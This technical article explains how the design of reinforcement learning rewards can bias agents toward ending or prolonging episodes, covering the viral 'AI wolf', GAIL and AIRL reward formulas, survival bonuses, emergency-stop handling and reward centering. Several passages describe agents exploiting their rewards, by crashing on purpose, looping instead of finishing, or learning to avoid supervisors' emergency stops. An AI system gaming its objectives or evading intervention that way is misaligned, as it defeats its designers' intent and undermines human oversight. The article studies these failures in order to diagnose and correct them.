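A penalty for every step reliably drives an agent towards its goal only if nothing else can stop the penalties. In 2021 a game that did not meet this condition went viral on the Chinese web. A simulated wolf received a reward of 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder and −0.1 for every second that passed without a catch. Hitting a boulder also killed the wolf, which stopped the time penalties. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that after 20,000 training iterations the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into a boulder instead. Many Weibo users related the wolf's behaviour to their own burnout.

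Suppose an episode lasts at most 20 seconds. A wolf that chases sheep and never catches one has a return of −2, while one that hits a boulder straight away has a return of −1. If a chase takes the full 20 seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return is $10p - 2$, which is better than −1 only when $p$ is above 10%. If successful chases take 10 seconds on average, the threshold falls to 9%. The time limit matters more. With a limit of 10 seconds, crashing is never better than chasing, and with a limit of 60 seconds, chasing is better only if the wolf catches a sheep more than half the time.

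A wolf that always catches a sheep within 20 seconds has a return of at least 8, so crashing is far from optimal. Crashing is better only for a wolf that hardly ever succeeds, as any wolf does at the start of training. The agents in MysteryPath faced a similar threshold, but they could wait without a penalty, whereas the wolf lost reward by waiting and could end the episode by crashing for a small penalty.

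One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf improved and eventually learned to hunt. This fits the arithmetic, but longer training does not reliably fix the problem. A wolf that dies within seconds gets little practice at catching sheep, so it can learn to hunt only if it still chases them sometimes.

Changing the rewards would also have helped. With a 20-second limit, a penalty of 2 for hitting a boulder makes an immediate crash no better than a failed chase. But an unskilled wolf also hits boulders by accident, so if the penalty is large enough, the wolf may do better to stand still. Removing the time penalty takes away the reason to crash, but the wolf then has no reason to hurry unless rewards are discounted.

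### Rewards from a discriminator

In imitation learning, a formula that looks neutral can cause the same problem. The agent learns from recordings of an expert doing the task, without a reward function from a designer. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the expert would do in each state. But small mistakes can lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are poor.

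Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, also lets the agent practise. A second network, the discriminator, receives state-action pairs from both the expert and the agent, and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that each pair came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with $D$, so the agent learns behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks.

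Researchers have used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward. The table shows three of them, with natural logarithms.

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Any number between 0 and 1 has a negative logarithm. $D$ and $1-D$ both lie in that range, so $\log D$ is always negative and $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive. The formula in the last column comes from a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and can take either sign.

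All three rewards rise with $D$, so each is higher for whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. They differ in whether they favour continuing an episode or ending it, because an agent receives zero once an episode is over. An agent whose rewards are all positive gives up further reward by ending the episode, while one whose rewards are all negative avoids further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

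Perfect imitation doesn't remove either bias. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so $D$ is 0.5 for everything they do. The positive formula then gives 0.69 for each step and the negative one gives −0.69. In an episodic task, these constant rewards shift the return by an amount that depends only on the episode's length.

### Why looping can beat finishing

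*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how survival bias works in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose it does so once, following the route 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal.

The discriminator compares how often the expert and the agent make each move. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the moves for both, so its $D$ is 0.5. The move from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so the best possible estimate of $D$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}/(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}) = 2/3$. The expert never goes back, so $D$ is 0 for that move. With the positive formula, the rewards are 0.69 for going from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back.

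At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 1.78, the route with one loop 2.44, and looping forever 34.8. The move back earns nothing, but it lets the agent go from 1 to 2 again and collect another 0.69. For the expert's route to be better, reaching the goal would have to bring about 50 times as much reward as going from 1 to 2, but it brings only 1.6 times as much. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which only make every reward smaller by the same factor.)

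Training the discriminator further may not correct this. If the agent stops going to the goal, only the expert makes that move, so its $D$ approaches 1 and its reward grows. But the reward would have to reach about 34.5 to outweigh looping, which requires $D$ to be within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Practical versions of GAIL cap the reward to keep training stable, so it may never get that high.

Jena and colleagues generalise the argument to an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for every expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive $R$. Or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one, for

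$$0 + \gamma R + 0 + \gamma^3 R + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

This is more than $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. Most practitioners use a discount factor close to 1, and at 0.99 the loop is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

The negative formula solves the three-state task. Going back now incurs a very large penalty, since $\log D$ has no lower limit as $D$ approaches 0, and the agent can stop the smaller penalties for other moves by finishing quickly. The formula fails in tasks where ending the episode is a mistake. Suppose a walking robot's episodes end when it falls or after 1,000 steps, and it imitates the expert so well that $D$ is always 0.5. Falling after 10 steps gives it a higher discounted return (−6.6) than staying up for all 1,000 (−69).

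### A hopping robot and a robot arm

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a reward formula can do when the agent learns nothing from the expert. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. The rewards came from an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the positive formula gave the same reward on every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. It had learned only to keep the episode going, which on Hopper is enough to reach that score. Good results with GAIL on such tasks may therefore owe less to imitation than they appear to.

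Jena and colleagues found the opposite effect in simple grid worlds where an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Agents with the negative formula and a discriminator fixed at 0.5 learned to reach the goal without demonstrations. Their reward is the action-penalty representation from the maze, except that each action is penalised by 0.69 instead of 1.

The positive formula completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour on a simulated Kuka robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to touch a chosen block in as few steps as possible, and in another it had to push one block against another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded the 600 demonstrations by steering the gripper. As in the three-state example, an agent whose rewards are always positive can collect them for staying near the expert's path without ever completing the task.

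A biased algorithm can also look better than it is if its bias happens to suit the benchmark. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, therefore includes a matched pair. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. All true rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well on the second and badly on the first, regardless of what it has learned from the expert.

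*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) seems to contradict Kostrikov and colleagues. Wang compared eight formulas on six standard control tasks, with five expert demonstrations each, and found that the positive formula worked well on all six. The table gives the scores for the three formulas discussed here; a score of 1 is about the expert's level.

| Task | Can failure end the episode? | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
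|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These results fit the theory of reward bias very well. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode runs to its time limit, and the three formulas score almost the same. In the other four tasks, a robot that fails ends its episode early, and only the positive formula works reliably. The experiment barely tests the positive formula's weakness, because five of the six tasks cannot end in success, and in the sixth, BipedalWalker, most of the reward comes before the finish.

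A positive reward can also be too high. Wang tried $e^D$, which never falls below 1, and it scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. Using $D$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1, worked about as well as the positive logarithm. Wang suspects that $e^D$ harms early training by giving a substantial reward even for actions that look nothing like the expert's. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) is consistent with this. Its reward function, found by automated search, stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for poor actions, while GAIL's reward is still clearly positive for nearly random behaviour. The new function may be easier to learn from, but it is never negative, so it can still reward looping more than finishing.

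### A learned reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the zero reward in the absorbing state, the state that follows the end of an episode. The zero is harmless if a designer has set the other rewards with it in mind, but when a discriminator produces them, their level relative to zero depends on the formula used to compute them.

The repair in Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) is to let the discriminator score the absorbing state too. Both the expert's recordings and the agent's experience now include steps in that state, marked by an extra input to the network. If $r_a$ is the learned reward for the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

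$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the three-state task, suppose the agent already imitates the expert perfectly and the positive formula gives 0.69 per step. The agent keeps receiving 0.69 forever after reaching the goal, so the expert's route has a return of 69.3. One loop lowers the return to 68.6, because the move back gives no reward, and looping forever returns only 34.8. Finishing is now best, even though every reward is still zero or above. The extra term has the same form as the correction for a shifted episodic task, except that the agent learns the amount from the demonstrations.

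In Hopper the repair has the opposite effect. The absorbing state is common in the agent's early experience but rare in the demonstrations, because a good expert rarely falls. The discriminator therefore gives it a low score, which discourages falling. Kostrikov and colleagues found that treating the steps in the absorbing state as ordinary experience was much more stable than adding the formula above directly to the last reward. With the repair, the robot arm that had failed with 600 demonstrations quickly learned both tasks.

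Jena and colleagues object that DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Their expert needs about 10 steps. If an agent receives the same reward on every step before and after the end, over 90% of its discounted return comes after the end, whichever door it opened. In tasks with several possible endings, both DAC and the negative formula converged to poor policies.

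They recommend the formula from AIRL, which can take either sign. Suppose an idealised discriminator gives $R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other. One step from the goal, finishing brings $R$, while looping brings

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \cdots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}.$$

So looping is worse than following the expert at any discount factor. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse, because the last reward is $-R$ instead of $R$. In the experiments, this formula did about as well as the others when reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, and clearly better when there were several ways.

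This argument is weak because it compares only policies that can already follow the expert. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, so $D$ is mostly below 0.5 and most rewards are negative. If $D$ is typically 0.1, the agent receives −2.2 per step and maximises its return by ending the episode early, as the unskilled wolf did. Kostrikov and colleagues observed this with AIRL, and Wang's near-zero scores on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant look like the same problem. A learned reward for the absorbing state is the better remedy for these tasks, while the two-signed formula suits tasks that can end in success or in failure.

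If success is the only way to end an episode, a designer can make every reward negative. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, when they improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. Their reward compares how likely an action is under a policy copied from demonstrations with how likely it is under random choice, so it is positive for actions that resemble the demonstrations. An agent could therefore accumulate reward by never completing the task. They bounded the reward and shifted it below zero. On a task of threading a part through a hole, the success rate rose from 14% to 92%. They credit the improvement to the design of the learned reward as a whole, and the shift was only one part of that design.

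### Survival bonuses

Designers of walking robots usually have the wolf's problem, because their reward functions include many penalties. A typical function rewards the robot for moving at the right speed and penalises it for faults such as high energy use and jerky movements. Early in training, the robot gets little reward and large penalties, so its total per step can be negative. Falling then improves its return, because it ends the episode. The common solution is a survival bonus, a constant positive reward for every step until the robot falls.

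*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) says the bonus keeps the robot from trying to end the episode early at the beginning of training. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robots that learn from human motion, adds a constant for the same reason and to keep the total reward positive. *TAGA* (2026), on humanoid robots crossing rough terrain, uses an "alive" reward with a weight of 3.0 and ends an episode under several conditions, including when the robot falls or when any part of it other than a foot touches the ground.

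The bonus matters less as the robot improves. Once two policies both stay up until the time limit, they collect the same bonus, so it no longer affects which has the higher return. In a task that ends with success, the bonus continues to affect the comparison, because an agent that finishes faster always collects less of it.

A large bonus can still make a walking robot too cautious. Suppose standing still is safe and earns only the bonus $c$ per step, while walking earns 2 more per step but carries a 1% chance of falling at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is $c/0.01$ for standing and $(c+2)/0.0199$ for walking. Standing becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 2, so walking is better at a bonus of 1 (151 against 100) and standing is better at a bonus of 3 (300 against 251).

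Benchmarks also differ in how they reward the last step. The appendix of *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes three examples. In its version of Ant, a four-legged robot receives a constant bonus of 1.0 even on the step that ends the episode. In its task for the Go1 robot dog, the bonus stops when the robot is in an unhealthy state, and a step's total reward cannot fall below zero. Its HalfCheetah task, unlike Wang's, can end early, with a penalty of 1 when it does. An algorithm with a bias towards long or short episodes could therefore rank differently on the three tasks for reasons unrelated to how well it learns to walk.

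### Using termination to enforce safety

Some recent methods deliberately use the threat of termination. If a robot violates a safety constraint, the method treats the episode as having ended with some probability $\delta$ and multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$. This deters violations only if the reward is positive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the multiplication shrinks penalties by the same factor. For example, a step with a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 3 for using too much power has a total reward of −2. If the robot also violates a constraint and $\delta$ is 0.9, the total rises to −0.2, so the robot does better by violating the constraint. The paper's remedy is to make every term zero or positive, so that the robot earns a bounded reward for smooth, efficient movement instead of a penalty for jerky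 or wasteful movement.

Even a term that most researchers treat as a technicality can bias an agent towards ending a task early or prolonging it. Algorithms with a bonus for random actions can measure randomness in two ways that differ only by a constant. The first uses the entropy of the policy, which lies between 0 and 1.39 when there are four actions. The second subtracts the policy's distance from a uniform choice, which gives a term between −1.39 and 0. In a continuing task, the choice makes no difference to the best policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the constant accumulates only while the agent survives, the second version becomes a penalty for staying alive. By the same logic, the first becomes a reward for staying alive.

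Agents that learn from records of which states they later reached can also overestimate their chance of success. If a robot survives half the time and reaches its goal in 80% of those cases, its chance of success is 40%, but an algorithm that uses only the cases in which it survived will estimate 80%. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies this error in a family of goal-reaching methods and corrects it by including the probability of survival in both the value estimates and the policy update. With this correction, the robots survived more often and reached more goals, with failure as the only safety signal.

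### Interruptions that are not endings

A training episode can stop even though the task could have gone on, for example when a supervisor presses an emergency button. An algorithm that treats the stop as a termination sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, whereas one that treats it as a truncation uses its own estimate of the next state's value, as though the episode had continued.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, isolated the effect of this choice. They took a partly trained policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down safely, and continued training it with emergency stops and an objective term that kept it close to its original behaviour. In one experiment they set the reward for a stop to zero, so the policy should have stayed as it was. But when they treated stops as terminations, the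 policy learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode cut off the value of all later steps, which alone acted as a large penalty.

They therefore treat stops as truncations. If $e$ is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the learning target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$ when a stop occurs, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. Being stopped then carries only the explicit penalty of 1. However, agents that learned only to avoid stops often stayed well above the ground, where nobody had reason to stop them, and never finished the task. Adding the term that favours the original policy gave them a reason to land.

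In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) found a similar hidden penalty when training a one-tenth-scale self-driving race car on a real track. After a crash, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and it drives on. The reward is the car's speed, minus a penalty for crashing that grows with speed. Standard methods treat each crash as the end of an episode, so on top of the crash penalty, they leave out all the reward the car will earn after it recovers. The faster the car can recover, the larger this error is.

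ReBound counts the value of driving after recovery but discounts it for the time recovery takes. Recovery took 38 steps on average, and $0.99^{38}$ is about 0.68. A crash should therefore reduce the car's future value by roughly a third, on top of the explicit penalty, whereas under the standard method the car loses all of that value.

On one simulated track, the standard method crashed in 70% of test runs, against 3% for ReBound, despite its larger penalty. Its average return was 53, against 140 for ReBound. Honda and colleagues attribute this to how well a neural network can fit each method's target. Under the standard method, the true value falls from about 26 to almost zero just before a crash. The network smoothed out this sudden drop, so its estimates were wrong close to the walls, where a fast car spends much of its time. The drop in ReBound was shallower and easier to learn.

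Treating recovery from a crash as instant was worse still. The car drove too aggressively and crashed in every test run. ReBound also had to subtract the average reward from every reward. Without this step, its return on the same track was only 47. On the real track, where each method was trained once, the car averaged 2.0 metres per second with ReBound and 1.4 with the standard method. The advantage depends on the underlying algorithm. With soft actor-critic, counting the value after a crash helped on two simulated tracks and hurt on the third.

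## Simulated robots whose every reward was raised by 100

If a crash delays a race car instead of ending its episode, driving becomes a continuing task. In theory, adding a constant to every reward then does not change which policy is best. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested this with four widely used algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Adding 100 to every reward made performance worse in 59 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task.

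Three of the algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), train a value network on stored experience and use it to improve the policy. The fourth, PPO, learns only from its latest experience. Five of the tasks never reset the robot, which has to swim, stand up, reach for a target, push an object or walk on four legs. In another five, a robot that falls or flips over goes back to its starting position and receives a penalty of 10. The last five use the same robots but let the policy decide when to reset. A reset never cuts off later rewards, so every policy receives the extra 100 on every step. If falling had ended the episode, the extra 100 would have been a large bonus for staying upright.

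Each algorithm had ten runs of 3 million steps on each task, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Wan and colleagues averaged the reward over the last 10,000 steps, subtracted the 100 again, and compared the result with what the same algorithm achieved on the original rewards:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(\bar r_{+100} - 100) - \bar r_{\text{random}}}{\bar r_{\text{original}} - \bar r_{\text{random}}} - 1.$$

Each $\bar r$ is an average reward per step, and $\bar r_{\text{random}}$ comes from a policy that acts at random. A change of −50% means the algorithm lost half its advantage over random behaviour, and −100% means it did no better than random. On Humanoid, for example, a random policy gets about 4.6 per step and PPO normally gets 7.65, so a change of −46% means PPO got about 6.2. The table shows the effect of adding 100 to every reward in the five tasks with automatic resets.

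| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93% | −96% | −55% | −70% |
| Ant | −137% | −126% | −85% | −63% |
| Hopper | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Humanoid | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Walker2d | −50% | −69% | −44% | −44% |

Across all 15 tasks, 13 of the 60 combinations ended up worse than random. The only improvement was 9%, for SAC on the four-legged robot without resets. Even with the original rewards, none of the algorithms reliably learned swimming, standing up or that four-legged task, so the percentages for those tasks compare one poor policy with another.

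Subtracting 100 from every reward made 56 of the 60 results worse, and the four exceptions came from the same three tasks. In the five tasks in the table, adding 100 worsened results more than subtracting it in 17 of 20 cases. We would expect this if positive shifts discourage exploration, as they did in the mazes. But subtracting 100 also made all 20 of these results worse, so exploration is probably not the whole explanation.

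In a separate experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the rewards unchanged and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. Performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations. On Humanoid with automatic resets, it fell by 42% to 75%. On the other four tasks in the table, DDPG, TD3 and SAC lost at most 16%, while PPO lost between 17% and 37%. In theory the higher discount factor should have helped, because it brings the objective closer to the average reward per step, which the study used to measure performance.

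### A constant of 10,000

The two failures have a common cause. Suppose a policy's long-run average reward is $\bar r$ per step, wherever it starts. Every reward is $\bar r$ plus some deviation, so the value of a state splits into two parts:

$$v_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(R_{t+1}-\bar r)\;\middle|\;S_0=s\right].$$

The first part is the same for every state, so only the second part, the centred value, helps in choosing between actions. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first part grows without limit, while the centred values approach fixed numbers.

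*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. The table gives the states' values and the effect of adding 100 to every reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
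| $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 added to every reward | 10,101.01 | 10,098.99 | 10,099.99 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$, centred | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

With the offset, the values of the best and worst states differ by about 2 in 10,100, or 0.02%. An error of 0.1% in a network's estimates, if it varies from state to state, is about five times as large as the difference the agent needs to detect.

The network also has to learn the constant of 10,000, starting from estimates near zero. Each update builds on the estimate for the next state, so even with perfect fitting the learned constant goes from 0 to 100, then to $100 + 0.99 \times 100 = 199$, and so on. Getting within 1 of 10,000 takes about 920 rounds of updates. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the constant is 100,000, and getting within 1 of it takes about 11,500 rounds. Some states get more updates than others along the way, which creates large differences between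 estimates that don't reflect which state is better.

Raising the discount factor enlarges the constant even if the rewards stay the same. A walking robot that averages a reward of 4 per step has a constant of 400 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,000 at 0.999. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would shrink the constant, but would also shrink the differences between states by the same factor.

PPO subtracts a baseline before it updates the policy, but the added constant doesn't cancel until the value network that produces the baseline has learned it. The baseline may still have limited the damage, since PPO was the only algorithm that never did worse than random when the rewards were raised by 100.

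Large constants harm neural networks outside reinforcement learning too. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a random number for each image of a handwritten digit, with the same constant added to every number. They then trained the networks on new random numbers. The larger the original constant, the worse the networks learned the new numbers, even when these were centred on zero. The experiment had no agent and no exploration, so the constant alone must have caused the harm. They found that the network represents the constant along a single direction in its internal features, which becomes much larger than everything else those features encode.

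The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a second mechanism. Value networks usually learn by minimising squared error, so a prediction far from a large target produces a large gradient, which can make the network's weights grow rapidly. In a similar experiment in *Stop Regressing* (2024), networks trained with squared error became slower to fit targets as the added constant grew. Networks that treat prediction as classification, assigning probabilities to a set of possible values, did better.

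### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centering, the remedy that Naik and colleagues propose, subtracts an estimate $\bar R$ of the average reward from every reward. In Q-learning the temporal-difference error becomes

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} - \bar R_t + \gamma\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t),$$

and the agent adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to the old estimate as before. If someone adds 100 to every reward, $\bar R$ rises by 100 and the estimates in $Q$ can stay as they were. The agent learns the constant once, as a single number, instead of separately for every state.

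The simplest estimate of the average uses the rewards the agent receives, with the update $\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta(R - \bar R)$. This works on-policy, when the agent is evaluating the same policy that it follows, but off-policy it can converge to the wrong value. One of the test problems in *Reward Centering* is a row of seven states, where stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives 1, and both lead back to the middle. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability averages 0.25 per step. An agent that evaluates this policy but goes right 70% of the time receives about 0.5 per step. If it subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.25, every value is too low by $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$.

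For off-policy algorithms, Naik and colleagues therefore update the average with the temporal-difference error:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta_t.$$

The factor $\eta$ sets how fast $\bar R$ changes relative to the value estimates. With a table of estimates that all start at zero, $\bar R$ always equals $\eta$ times their sum, so it absorbs most of any constant they share. If an agent visits 100 state-action pairs equally often, with $\eta = 1/16$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar R$ settles at 99.8% of the average reward. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bellman Error Centering* that this rule strictly centres the temporal-difference errors, not the rewards, and prove that a version of it converges when the value function is linear in its parameters.

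The idea of subtracting the average reward comes from methods that maximise the average reward per step without discounting. R-learning (1993) and differential temporal-difference learning (2021) sum the differences between each reward and the average, and this sum stays finite even at $\gamma = 1$. Reward centering combines the same subtraction with a discount factor. Discounting makes learning easier to analyse because each round of updates shrinks the errors in the value estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Without discounting, an error shared by all the estimates never shrinks, and *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies this lack of guaranteed shrinkage as the main technical obstacle.

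Naik and colleagues first tested centering with tabular Q-learning on a queueing problem. Jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the typical size of the learned values.

| $\gamma$ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

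The constant should be about ten times as large at $\gamma = 0.999$ as at 0.99, so a value of 1,434 suggests that the uncentred agent was still learning the constant when training stopped. It also performed worse at high discount factors, whereas the centred agent kept improving up to $\gamma = 1$. When Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward, plain Q-learning behaved very differently in each case, while centred Q-learning hardly changed. They found similar results with a DQN that moves a crate to catch falling fruit.

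Wan and colleagues then applied centering to their larger robot tasks. The table averages the changes over the five tasks with automatic resets.

| Change to the task | Centering | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 added to every reward | No | −88% | −99% | −64% | −50% |
| | Yes | −2% | +1% | −2% | +1% |
| 100 subtracted from every reward | No | −60% | −56% | −53% | −47% |
| | Yes | 0% | −3% | 0% | +2% |
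| $\gamma$ raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | No | −25% | −16% | −22% | −32% |
| | Yes | −1% | −3% | 0% | −6% |

Centering almost completely removed the effect of the offset, which is strong evidence that the offset caused the worse performance. Centering also helped with the original rewards. On Humanoid with automatic resets, it roughly doubled the advantage of DDPG and TD3 over random behaviour, measured over a million steps of training. Updating $\bar R$ from the temporal-difference error worked best overall, although the simple running average did surprisingly well even with off-policy algorithms.

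High discount factors remained a problem in some of the harder tasks. On the four-legged robot without resets, centred TD3 still lost 66% of its advantage when $\gamma$ was raised to 0.999. A longer horizon makes a task harder in ways unrelated to the constant added to the rewards.

The estimate of the average reward can become unstable in a deep network. Rojas and Lee (2026) found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* when they trained an undiscounted Q-learner on the video game Breakout. An update to a table changes one value estimate by exactly $\alpha\delta$, but an update to a network can change that estimate by a different amount and change other estimates too. An average updated from $\delta$ accumulates these discrepancies, and in some of their experiments it diverged. It stayed stable when they updated it from the actual change in the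 network's predictions. On another game, Pong, discounted learning with centering was stable under both update rules but performed better with the second.

### Centering when episodes end

Plain centering subtracts the average reward once per step, so the total subtracted from a return depends on how many steps it covers. Honda and colleagues had to adjust for this with their race car because their algorithm treats a crash and the recovery from it as a single transition. If the recovery takes 38 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right amount to subtract is the discounted sum of the average reward over those steps, which is about 32 times the average.

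In an episodic task, plain centering can therefore change which policy is best, like any other reward shift. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze with a reward of −1 for every move. The average reward is −1, so every centred reward is zero, and a policy that wanders for a thousand moves gets the same return as one that goes straight to the goal. They therefore restricted their method to continuing tasks.

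De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, extended it to episodic ones. Let $b$ be the amount that the agent subtracts from each reward. Subtracting it from the zero rewards after the end of the episode as well gives

$$-b - \gamma b - \gamma^2 b - \cdots = \frac{-b}{1-\gamma}.$$

De Asis and colleagues give the terminal state this value instead of zero. If $T$ steps remain, the centred return is then

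$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k(R_{t+k+1}-b) - \gamma^T\frac{b}{1-\gamma} = G_t - b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} - b\,\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = G_t - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

$T$ cancels out, so every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. For a fixed $b$, potential-based shaping gives this same correction for a shifted episodic task.

In the maze, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = -1$. The terminal state now has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Every move has a centred reward of 0 instead of a penalty, and the last move also adds the discounted terminal value, so it contributes $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A route of three moves has a return of $0.81 \times 9 = 7.29$ and a route of five moves has a return of 5.90, so the shorter route is better again.

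The formula divides by $1-\gamma$, so it cannot be used for undiscounted episodes. De Asis and colleagues therefore redefine $b$ as a constant added to every value instead of one subtracted from every reward. The agent then subtracts $(1-\gamma)b$ from the reward on ordinary steps and $b$ on the last step. At $\gamma = 1$, it subtracts $b$ only once, on the last step, however long the episode was. They prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy and a linear value function, with or without discounting.

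They first tested Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, with 100 runs per setting. Centering clearly sped up learning when every step had a reward of −1, but made little difference when the only reward was 1 at the goal. They expected this, since values vary more across the grid when every step has a penalty. The speedup is still a little surprising, because a penalty for every step makes zero starting values optimistic, and full centering would remove that optimism. The best setting updated $b$ at a thousandth of the rate of the value estimates, which may have preserved the optimism early on.

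De Asis and colleagues then tested centering with streaming algorithms, which learn from each step as it happens and store no past experience. On five miniature versions of Atari games, with 30 runs each, centering improved results on four and made little difference on the fifth. On five simulated robots, it improved results considerably for Ant and HalfCheetah and did not worsen them for the other three. It also helped a robot arm that received −1 for every step until it reached a target.

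Across these streaming tests, the centred version never did worse than the original once $\eta$ was tuned. This was partly to be expected, because the two algorithms are almost the same when $\eta$ is near zero, and only the centred one had this extra setting to tune. The tests did not include algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as DDPG or SAC, or rewards with large offsets added. The proof shows that an offset need not change the best policy in an episodic task, but nobody has yet repeated the +100 experiment in such tasks.

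If a robot can start again after a fall, a designer can also treat the sequence of attempts as one continuing task, where plain centering is safe. But, as with the race car, a failure then reduces the return much less. On Humanoid, Wan and colleagues found that SAC trained this way, with a penalty of 10, fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times after episodic training. Its average reward was also higher with continuing training, at 8.0 per step against 6.2. In a further test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from 215 to about 2, while the average reward, not counting the penalties, stayed at 7.6.

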